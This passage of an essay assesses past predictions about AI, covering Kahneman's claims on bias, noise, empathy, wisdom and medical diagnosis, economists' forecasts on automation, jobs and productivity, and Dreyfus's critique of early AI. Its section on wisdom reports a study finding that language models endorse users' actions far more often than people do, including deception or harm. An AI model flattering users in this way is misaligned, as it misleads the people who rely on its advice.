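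His other remarks on timing also came from AI researchers. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he endorsed LeCun's comparison of AI research to crossing mountains without knowing how many lie ahead, and he dismissed the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts as "off the wall". He had also shared a conference panel with Hinton and LeCun, according to *Panels and Podcasts*. Talking to the leading researchers made him better informed than most outsiders, but it also means his view of the pace adds little evidence for readers who have already heard from them.

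### Statistics without noise

Computers are better than people at statistical calculation, but Kahneman also claimed that a robot would avoid the errors people make when a story distracts them from the numbers. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2025), Chen, Kirshner and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for 18 well-known human biases. The models showed human-like biases in nearly half of the tests. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a correct mathematical answer, but sometimes more biased on questions of preference. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a system that learns from human writing can pick up human errors, which Kahneman did not mention when he described his robot.

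He was also wrong to assume that machines would be free of noise, at least for the chatbots most people now use. A formula gives the same answer to the same question every time, as he told Brynjolfsson, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Horace He (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, switched that randomness off, gave a model the same request 1,000 times, and still got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in batches, and the size of each batch slightly changed how the computer rounded its figures. After Horace He's team rewrote the arithmetic, all 1,000 answers were identical. Engineers can therefore remove this noise, which nobody can do with a person, but ordinary users should not assume that they have. Differently worded answers may also reach the same conclusion, so the experiment does not show how much the model's judgement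 varied.

### Emotional intelligence

Kahneman's prediction about emotional intelligence has come true on standard written tests. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six language models averaged 81% correct on five tests that psychologists use on people, compared with 56% for the people in the original studies. A typical question describes an emotional situation and asks which feeling or response fits it best. Choosing the best answer from a list is easier than comforting someone in person, so these tests cover only part of what most people mean by emotional intelligence.

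Kahneman was wrong about what AI could already do. He said in 2017 that it could read faces better than people. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) tested people and eight programs on more than 900 videos of facial expressions. The people identified a little over 70% correctly, and the programs between 48% and 62%.

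He also disagreed with LeCun, who had told the 2017 conference that people would always prefer emotional contact with other people. Recent experiments give each of them some support. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova et al., 2025), 556 people compared written replies to someone else describing a personal experience. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis-line workers, even when they knew which were which. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin et al., 2025), 6,282 participants across nine studies themselves received AI-written replies, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They found the replies more empathic when they thought a person had written them, and some chose to wait for a human reply when they could have had one from an AI immediately.

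Neither experiment tests his prediction about old people, who would be choosing between their own children and a robot that lives with them. He said only that he could imagine "many" of them preferring the robot, so even a good survey might not settle whether he was right.

### Wisdom

Kahneman defined wisdom as "broad framing", or not taking too narrow a view. There is no accepted test of this, so his claim can't be scored. But someone with a broad view should at least give the same advice when a question is worded differently. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave moral dilemmas to several language models and to a sample of Americans. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers asked the question the other way round. The models were also more likely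 than people to favour doing nothing over acting.

A wise adviser also tells people when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses of 11 models with those of people. The models approved of what users had done about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. One likely reason is that companies train models partly on users' ratings, and users like to hear that they are right. This is evidence against the idea that a machine becomes wise simply by learning enough, but it is weak evidence about what machines could eventually do, because a company could train for blunter advice.

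### Medical diagnosis

Kahneman's claims about diagnosis have held up best. When he said in November 2018 that programs were better than people at diagnosis in dermatology, he could have cited *Man against machine*, which Haenssle and colleagues had published that year. It compared 58 dermatologists with a neural network on 100 images of skin lesions. When both caught the same share of melanomas, the network correctly cleared 82.5% of the harmless lesions and the dermatologists 71.3%. But diagnosing from an image is different from examining a patient, and dermatologists do much more than classify images.

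Later systems have been tested on more of a doctor's work. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft built a test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with a short description of the patient, and the doctor or program has to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's best system was right in 85.5% of cases. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20%, but they could not consult colleagues, books or the internet, and the journal chooses its cases for being unusual.

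Ordinary emergency patients make a fairer test. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of fewer than 80 patients at a Boston hospital. Using only what staff knew when each patient arrived, the model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in about two thirds of cases. Two senior doctors did so in about half. The doctors who marked the answers did not know which came from the AI. The model only read notes that hospital staff had written, much as Meehl's formulas used facts that people had collected.

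Some evidence also supports letting AI make the final decision. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% of those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must often have ignored good advice or failed to ask for it.

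People are still needed, because somebody has to describe the symptoms to the machine. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. When the researchers entered the full description, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who consulted the same models in their own words identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group using their usual sources. Many left out important details or misunderstood the reply.

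Kahneman told Adams that some medical specialties were "clearly in danger of being replaced", at least for diagnosis. The largest trial of AI in cancer screening points to a smaller change. In MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results *The Lancet* published in January 2026, about 106,000 women had mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is usual. In the other, an AI decided whether each scan needed one reader or two. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 per thousand in the other, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

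### Business judgement

Kahneman's modest claim in 2017, that companies would have software to help them judge a merger, has come true, since any executive can now ask a chatbot about one. It is harder to tell whether the advice is good. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi and colleagues (2025) had language models and human experts rank two sets of 60 business models. A single AI evaluation was often inconsistent and biased, but combining many evaluations from different models and prompts produced a ranking close to the experts'. Kahneman also recommended averaging to correct for inconsistent judgments by underwriters. The study used the experts' opinions as its standard, however, so it could not have shown an AI doing better than the experts.

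*VCBench* (2025) used real outcomes instead. It gave nine language models anonymous profiles of 9,000 company founders and asked which had succeeded. Most of the models did better than its human benchmarks, which included leading venture-capital firms. However, the investors had chosen among live companies, while the models judged past cases and may have recognized some founders even though the profiles were anonymous. A founder's career history is also only a small part of a business proposal.

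Neither study compares an AI with a chief executive on proposals whose results are still unknown, which is what testing the 2022 claim requires. Such a test would take years, and it would have to deal with the proposals a company rejects, since nobody learns how those would have turned out. Kahneman's "decade or two" ends between 2032 and 2042.

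## How have economists' predictions about machines and human work aged?

Economists study what happened when earlier machines took over work, so their claims about how machines affect work should be more reliable than their claims about what machines will be able to do. Their record over the past century roughly fits this. They have both overestimated and underestimated what machines could do, while several of their claims about jobs and incomes have held up well, at least on the direction of change.

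### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930) as the Great Depression began. He warned of "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that by about 2030, living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high as in 1930. He also thought a fifteen-hour week might then be enough to satisfy people's need for work.

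Keynes based this on compound growth. Living standards need to grow only 1.4% a year to quadruple in a century, and 2.1% a year to increase eightfold. He estimated that technical efficiency in Europe grew more than 1% a year even in a bad period, and American factory output per head had risen 40% between 1919 and 1925.

Keynes's income prediction came true early, even though he had assumed no important wars or rise in population and the world had both. Income per person is now roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and six times in the United States.

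Keynes's prediction of a fifteen-hour week is almost certain to fail. Full-time employees in both countries still work more than twice that, and Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, while the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. Keynes thought the desire to be superior to others might be insatiable, but he expected people to choose leisure once they had met the needs they feel whatever their neighbours have. Many chose to buy more instead, or never received enough of the gains to have the choice. He was wrong about people and the distribution of income, and knowing more about machines would not have corrected that.

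Later writers sometimes make Keynes's prediction sound less accurate than it was. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* describes him as predicting that technology would remove the need for work. He thought that for ages to come everybody would need to do some work to be contented, and he wanted people to share the remaining work.

Keynes made one capability claim, that within his readers' lifetimes farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the human effort they then took. He was right about farming. About one American worker in five worked on a farm in 1930, and fewer than one in fifty does now. Most of those workers or their children found other jobs, and American unemployment was about 4% at the start of 2025. His description of technological unemployment as "temporary" has therefore held up so far, though he did not say how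 long a temporary phase could last.

### Will workers go the way of horses?

Other economists have been less confident that new jobs would appear. *The New Division of Labor* (Levy and Murnane, 2004) opens with a memorandum from March 1964, in which a committee warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers were likely to create mass unemployment soon. The signers included Gunnar Myrdal, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and Linus Pauling, the chemist whose claims about vitamin C made him Ballantyne's example of a trespasser. Mass unemployment did not come soon. The American unemployment rate fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969.

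Wassily Leontief won a Nobel prize for showing how industries depend on one another's products. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) expected people to lose their place as the most important factor in production, much as horses did in farming when tractors replaced them. *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?* notes that he also worried about how the gains from technology would be spread across income groups.

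A common reply is comparative advantage, the principle Simon used to argue that people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest lead. It explains why there may always be something useful for people to do, but it does not guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on. Suppose a horse does work worth $3 a day and costs $2 a day to feed and stable. If a tractor can do the same work for $1, no farmer will pay more than $1 for the horse's work, so the horse can still plough but its work no longer covers the $2 it costs to keep.

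People have defences that horses lacked. They can learn a different job, though this helps only if machines do not take over that job too. They can also own shares in the companies that make the machines and vote to tax those companies' profits.

Leontief gave no date, so his prediction cannot be proved wrong, but labour's share of output gives a rough test of its direction. In the United States that share was a little over 60% in the early 1980s, and *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 55.5% in 2025. By this measure, Leontief was right that labour would become less important, though economists disagree about how much of the fall was due to machines and how much to trade, weaker unions or the power of large firms. His comparison with horses has not held for employment, which rose from about 100 million Americans in 1983 to more than 160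 million in 2025.

### Tasks that computers would not master

Levy and Murnane tried to identify which work people would keep doing. According to the blog post *Reflections on the revolution in automobiles*, they placed tasks on a spectrum from those that people can reduce to rules, such as arithmetic or deciding on a mortgage from a credit score, to those that depend on recognizing patterns. Their main example of pattern recognition was driving in traffic. A driver turning left across oncoming cars has to make sense of traffic lights, shopfronts, trees and perhaps a policeman, all at once. In a passage that Farnam Street reprints, they found it "hard to imagine the set of rules" that could reproduce this.

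The claim seemed safe at the time. In March 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a million dollars for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 150 miles of desert, and the best entry travelled just over seven miles. In 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with a person ready to take over. By 2026 driverless taxis were turning left across traffic every day in several American cities, though, as LeCun says, no car can yet drive everywhere a person can.

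Levy and Murnane's premise was sound, because nobody ever wrote down the full set of rules for driving. Engineers instead trained neural networks on examples, and the networks learned patterns that no programmer could have stated. The mistake, a common one among economists, was to assume that a computer can do only what a person can spell out. The economist Daniel Susskind writes that economists usually divide jobs into tasks and ask which ones a machine can do, and that this method has often led them to underestimate technology. He too gives driving as an example.

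Levy and Murnane's prediction about how computers would affect jobs aged better. They expected repetitive jobs to shrink and jobs that involve solving new problems or dealing with people to grow, and this broadly happened in rich countries over the next fifteen years or so. It is harder to say how much of the change was due to computers. In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands*, a paper adapted from the book, Levy and Murnane point out that computers and foreign competition replace workers in similar occupations.

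They thought the safest kinds of work were complex communication, such as teaching or persuading, and solving problems that have no standard solution. Neither is as safe as it looked, because AI can now hold a conversation on almost any subject and has advanced furthest in mathematical research.

### Forty-seven per cent of jobs

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, saw driverless cars as a sign that machines would take over more than routine tasks. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated which occupations computers could take over. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm on those labels and nine features of each job, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs, to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations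 could be automated. About 47% of American employees worked in occupations with a probability above 70%.

Frey and Osborne made a capability claim. They said these occupations were potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. Many newspapers reported it as an effect claim, that machines would destroy nearly half of all jobs. Nothing like that has happened. The number of Americans on payrolls grew from about 136 million in 2013 to more than 155 million in 2025.

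The probabilities give some indication of which jobs grow. In *What Happened to Jobs at High Risk of Automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) used a later version of the measure to compare occupations in 21 countries. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and by 18% in low-risk ones.

However, the ranking now looks like a poor forecast of what AI would do first. It gave mathematicians about a 5% probability of automation and writers about 4%, compared with 94% for waiters and 88% for construction labourers. At the end of 2026, AI can prove important theorems and write fluent prose, but robots cannot do the ordinary work of a restaurant or a building site. Machine-learning researchers helped produce the original labels, so technical expertise did not prevent the mistake.

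The total also depended on the method. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks individual workers said they did, because two people with the same job title may do different work. They estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. Anyone using either number to predict the effect on employment would also need to estimate how quickly employers would buy the machines and what the workers would do next.

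### Two economists on how close AI is

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, tried to forecast human-level AI from researchers' estimates of past progress rather than their predictions. In 2012 he reported asking AI researchers what share of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10%, and they had not noticed progress speeding up. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

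Hanson's method had an advantage over asking when human-level AI will arrive, because it drew on progress that researchers had seen in their own subfields. But his survey was small and informal, and his calculation works only if the pace stays the same. At that pace, AI would have moved another 3.5 to 7% of the way to human level between 2012 and 2026. That is far too little for language or mathematics, though it may not be so far off for robots. The estimate cannot be called false while human-level AI does not exist, but its main assumption, a constant pace, has failed. Neural networks began to win the main image recognition contests in the year he published it.

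Scholl and Hanson also studied automation's effects, with much more data. For *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (2020), they collected about 1,500 reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job were between 1999 and 2019. On the whole, pay and employment changed no differently in jobs that became more automated than in other jobs. This is good evidence against the idea that automation was already destroying work in those years. It is little help in judging the effects of language models, which firms began to use widely only after 2019.

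Tyler Cowen, the economist who interviewed Kahneman, made the opposite kind of capability claim when OpenAI released its model o3 on 16 April 2025. He wrote on his blog Marginal Revolution, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He based this on his own use of the model, and suggested that readers ask it lots of questions and consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and wrote that people know AGI, like pornography, when they see it.

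Cowen gave no definition, so we cannot judge his claim by his own standard, but it fails by the published definitions. Six months after o3 appeared, the best AI system could do only 2.5% of the jobs on the Remote Labor Index. A professor's questions are a narrow test because they are mostly about things that people have written down.

In the same post, Cowen expected AGI to matter little as a social event because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. Earlier that year he had guessed that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. His view that AGI had arrived was one of the boldest claims by any economist about AI's capabilities, but he expected only moderate effects. Someone who heard only the claim about AGI could easily have misjudged what he expected to happen.

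### How much will AI add to productivity?

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, expects a much smaller effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital. The central formula is short:

gain in productivity = share of work that AI takes over or assists × saving in cost on that work

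Acemoglu used other researchers' estimates that AI could affect about 20% of work and that firms would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of that within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all work. Early experiments suggested a saving of about 27% in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of total costs, so this is a saving of about 14.4% in total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over ten years, or roughly 0.07 percentage points a year. He thought even that was too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn.

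The capability figures in this calculation are out of date, because they describe what researchers expected of models from 2023, and AI has since improved a great deal at long and difficult tasks. But the formula also shows how much better AI would have to be to change the conclusion. If firms used it on half of the exposed work instead of 23%, and the saving were twice as large, productivity would rise by 2.9% over ten years, a welcome but modest gain of a little under 0.3 points a year.

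Larger gains require AI to do something the formula leaves out, such as speeding up research so that people invent more. Acemoglu doubted that this would matter much within ten years. The mathematical results of 2026 make that doubt harder to defend, although a proof raises productivity only if someone eventually puts it to practical use.

Other economists reach much higher figures. Karger and colleagues cite Aghion and Bunel, who estimate the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's estimate. Aghion and Bunel also started from ratings of the tasks GPT-4 could do, but made different assumptions about how many firms would adopt it and how many tasks would be worth automating.

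The productivity figures available in 2026 can't settle this. Total factor productivity grew by about 1% a year in the five years to 2025, and it often changes by several tenths of a point for reasons unrelated to AI, so an effect of 0.07 points would be too small to detect. A gain of a full point a year would eventually be hard to miss and would refute Acemoglu, but his ten-year forecast runs until about 2034.

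### AI and jobs so far

The clearest sign that AI has begun to affect employment comes from young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since chatbots became common. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had changed little. In an August 2026 update, the three economists put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

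It is still unclear how much of this is due to AI. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar fall among young workers but no strong link to whether their employer had adopted AI. If AI were the main cause, the firms that use it should have cut back the most. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly stable, and Davis found that wages had not fallen in the sectors most exposed to AI.

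So far, the evidence fits Keynes's prediction of temporary maladjustment better than Leontief's comparison of workers to horses. This is a weak test of either, because AI in 2026 still fails at much ordinary office work and most firms have had only a few years to reorganize around it.

### A survey that separates ability from effect

Most predictions about AI and the economy combine a claim about what AI will be able to do with a claim about how it will affect the economy. Karger and colleagues asked about the two separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

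Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of well-known names, which included Nobel prize winners. Another 24 study the economics of AI, and 43 study growth and technology. The survey therefore reached people who seldom appear in newspapers, which reduces the selection effect that distorts public statements. Some selection remains, because only about 2.5% of the experts the researchers contacted ended up in the final sample. The participating economists were also younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers reweighted their answers to correct for this.

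Everyone gave a probability to three descriptions of AI in 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

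A machine had to do these things as cheaply and reliably as people, but firms did not need to have adopted it. Economists gave slow progress an average probability of 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

Participants then predicted how the economy would develop based on their actual beliefs about AI, and made separate predictions assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The table gives the economists' median predictions for the United States, based on their actual beliefs and assuming rapid progress.

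| | Recent level | 2030 | 2030 if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in GDP | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Annual growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61% | about 59% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
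| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75% | 75% | 80% |

Economists actually expected an economy much like today's, even though they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Their growth forecast for 2030 was still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were close to 2%. Their most common reason for expecting so little change was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, because firms had to reorganize before they could use them well. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

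The economists expected large changes if AI progress is rapid, but all of them have precedents. Annual growth would be 3.5% instead of 2.5%, making the American economy about 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be. The share of adults in the workforce would fall below 60%, as it last was in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. The richest tenth would hold 80% of wealth, as they last did in 1939. Unemployment would reach only 6%, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed.

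Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million of the workers lost by 2050 if it progresses rapidly. In that scenario, labour force participation falls seven points from its early 2026 level of 62%. It falls 2.8 points even with slow progress, mostly because the population is ageing. The 4.2-point difference, applied to about 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which they round down.

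The other groups expected the same kinds of change, but not the same amounts:

| | Growth in 2050 | Growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Adults in the workforce in 2050 | Adults in the workforce in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55% |
| People working on AI | 3% | 5.3% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60% | 57.7% |

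Every group's median forecast was far below the growth of 30% a year that some writers on AI consider possible. Karger and colleagues admit that respondents may have been more cautious because the survey displayed past figures prominently beside each question.

These medians are also very uncertain. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' 80% ranges for 2050 after rapid progress as 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for participation. At 45.5% participation, tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

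### What do economists disagree about?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about what machines will be able to do. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of spread equal to the average squared distance from the mean. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters of growth in 2030.

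| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

Each is also a little unsure of their own growth figures, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points if progress is rapid and 0.6 otherwise.

Pooling their views gives an average chance of rapid progress of 25%. Since A considers it four times as likely as B does, A gets four fifths of the weight in the rapid case, where pooled growth is (0.8 × 8) + (0.2 × 6) = 7.6%. Without rapid progress, A gets two fifths of the weight, and pooled growth is 2.24%. The overall mean is (0.25 × 7.6) + (0.75 × 2.24) = 3.58%.

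Next comes the part of the spread that exists because nobody knows which case will happen:

0.25 × (7.6 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)² = 5.39

The total variance is 6.05, so 89% of it comes from the difference between the two cases. The other 11% would remain even if everyone knew how fast AI would progress.

Finally, the method separates disagreement between the forecasters from each one's own uncertainty. If A and B both accepted the pooled growth figures and differed only about the chance of rapid progress, A would expect growth of 4.38% and B 2.78%. The variance of those two numbers is 0.65, so their disagreement about AI contributes 11% of the total variance. A similar calculation within each case shows that their disagreement about the economy contributes 3%. In this invented example, Cunningham would be right.

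The real economists gave very different results:

| Source of the spread | A and B | Economists on growth in 2030 | Economists on workforce participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about how fast AI will progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Disagreement about the economy, given the pace of AI | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's own doubt about the pace of AI | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
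| Each forecaster's own doubt about the economy, given the pace of AI | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |

Disagreement about the economy contributes roughly fifty times as much as disagreement about AI to the differences among economists' growth forecasts for 2030. Economists do disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, with a quarter giving it a chance of 6.7% or less and another quarter giving it 20% or more. But the median economist thinks rapid progress would raise growth only from 2.5% to 3.3%, so a 13-point difference in probability changes the forecast by about 0.1 points. Even when all of them assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%.

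The result therefore depends on the economists' belief that even very capable AI would have moderate effects. For Forecaster A, who expects growth of 8% after rapid progress, the likelihood of that progress matters a great deal. Anyone who shares A's view of the economy would be wrong to conclude from the survey that the pace of AI hardly matters.

Only some of the disagreement about the economy is about powerful AI. For growth in 2030, 5.6 of the 16.1 percentage points come from the rapid case, and the rest from what economists expect if progress is slow or moderate. The 5.6 is still far larger than the 0.3 for disagreement about AI's pace, so Cunningham's claim does not fit these economists. Some of this disagreement may come from people imagining different machines when they read the same description, but Karger and colleagues think this effect is small, because most participants who departed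 from the description made the same changes, assuming better software and worse robots.

In February 2026, a separate panel answered a shorter version of the questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but the panel's economists forecast slightly lower growth in 2030 if progress is rapid (3%, compared with 3.3% in the main survey). The two panels contained different people, so the higher probability does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

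Economists' opinions are therefore most useful on what would happen to jobs and growth if machines became capable enough, and on this question people who build AI are the outsiders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. He knows far more than most economists about what the models will be able to do, but the forecast also depends on how fast firms adopt them and what dismissed workers do next. Even the people in the survey who work on AI gave a median forecast of 8% unemployment in 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

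The same results are a reason not to rely on one economist, however famous. Economists who agreed completely about AI would still disagree widely about workforce participation in 2050, and the survey's AI specialists would disagree even more. The median forecast of 69 economists is a better guide than a quotation from one of them, but there is little history to support even the median if AI progresses rapidly. People remained better at most kinds of work than the machines economists have studied, so displaced workers could move to other work. Rapid progress would remove much of that advantage, leaving workers closer to the position of Leontief's horses than any workforce economists have observed.

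## How have outsiders who said machines would fall short done?

Levy and Murnane were wrong about driving because they mistook the limits of one method, writing down rules, for the limits of computers. Scholars outside AI who doubted the field have often made the same mistake. Their statements can mean that the methods in use will fail, that success will take a long time, or that machines can never do the task. Someone may be right about the methods of 1965 and still wrong about what machines can ever do.

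### Dreyfus and the boundary that was near

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known early case against AI. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, he reviewed programs that played games, solved problems, translated languages and recognized patterns. In each area he found early success followed by unexpected difficulty. He also compared the optimists' predictions with the results. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had written that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. Machines were still not doing this by 1965.

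Dreyfus thought the programs lacked an ability people use all the time, which is to keep possibilities at the edge of their attention and notice when one becomes important. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but occasionally another fact matters, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. A program must either check every possibly relevant fact and never finish, or leave some out from the start and sometimes miss the one that decides the race.

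He therefore expected progress in rote tasks and in simple formal ones, such as logic and draughts. He expected little in chess and almost none in everyday language, where significant advances would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", for which the only existing model was the human brain. Of the limits of digital computers, he wrote, "The boundary is near". But he did not rule out eventual success, noting that people did turn lead into gold after they stopped working as alchemists and learned about the atomic nucleus.

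Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique of 1960s methods "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", and later history supports this view. Programs built from handwritten rules never became good at ordinary conversation, but systems that learned from examples did. Muehlhauser also thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed in the style of the time. Taken literally, Dreyfus's claim about digital computers is false, because today's leading AI systems run on them.

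The later book gives some support to each reading. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) called the human way of dealing with a situation "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques", which leaves room for new techniques. But he also thought that a machine would need a body to use a natural language, and chatbots have none. He acknowledged that a digital machine can imitate even an analogue computer if a precise mathematical function describes what the analogue computer does. An artificial neural network is such a function, so the different sort of computer he was waiting for turned out to be a program that digital computers can run.

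In a long and hostile reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), the AI researcher Seymour Papert accused Dreyfus of confusing three separate claims, that AI was limited in principle, that it had made little recent progress, and that it was close to a limit. His best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a million times the capacity could do. According to a comparison that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704, a leading computer of the 1950s. The extra power mattered a great deal, though mostly for neural networks, which few researchers were using in 1968.

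Papert was less convincing when he insisted that AI was not stagnating, since by 1972 most researchers in the field admitted they were disappointed. He also rejected one of Dreyfus's better ideas, that a chess player who could ask a machine to calculate selected lines would be a formidable opponent. For some years around 2000, such teams did outplay both grandmasters and programs. When another scientist defended this kind of cooperation at a RAND meeting in 1966, Papert called it "unprincipled" to agree with any of Dreyfus's conclusions.

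### What Dreyfus said about chess

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", which described the programs he knew. One by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, which beat him easily. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his 1965 sentence as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction, and in 1972 he made the same complaint about Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock*. In a popular version of the story, he declared that no computer would ever play decent chess and then lost to one.

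Dreyfus was right about what he had written. But Papert reasonably asked why Dreyfus had mentioned the weakness of chess programs if he wasn't making a point about the future. That weakness was part of his evidence that the boundary was near, so a much stronger program should have made him less confident of it.

Dreyfus also made a mistake about chess that the popular story leaves out. In 1972 he wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have stopped improving, and that this was to be expected given the limits of digital computers. But chess programs kept improving, and one beat Kasparov in 1997. It won largely by calculation, so Dreyfus was right that imitating a human player was a poor way to build a champion. He had noticed in 1965 that programs relying on plain calculation did at least as well as those using human-style rules of thumb.

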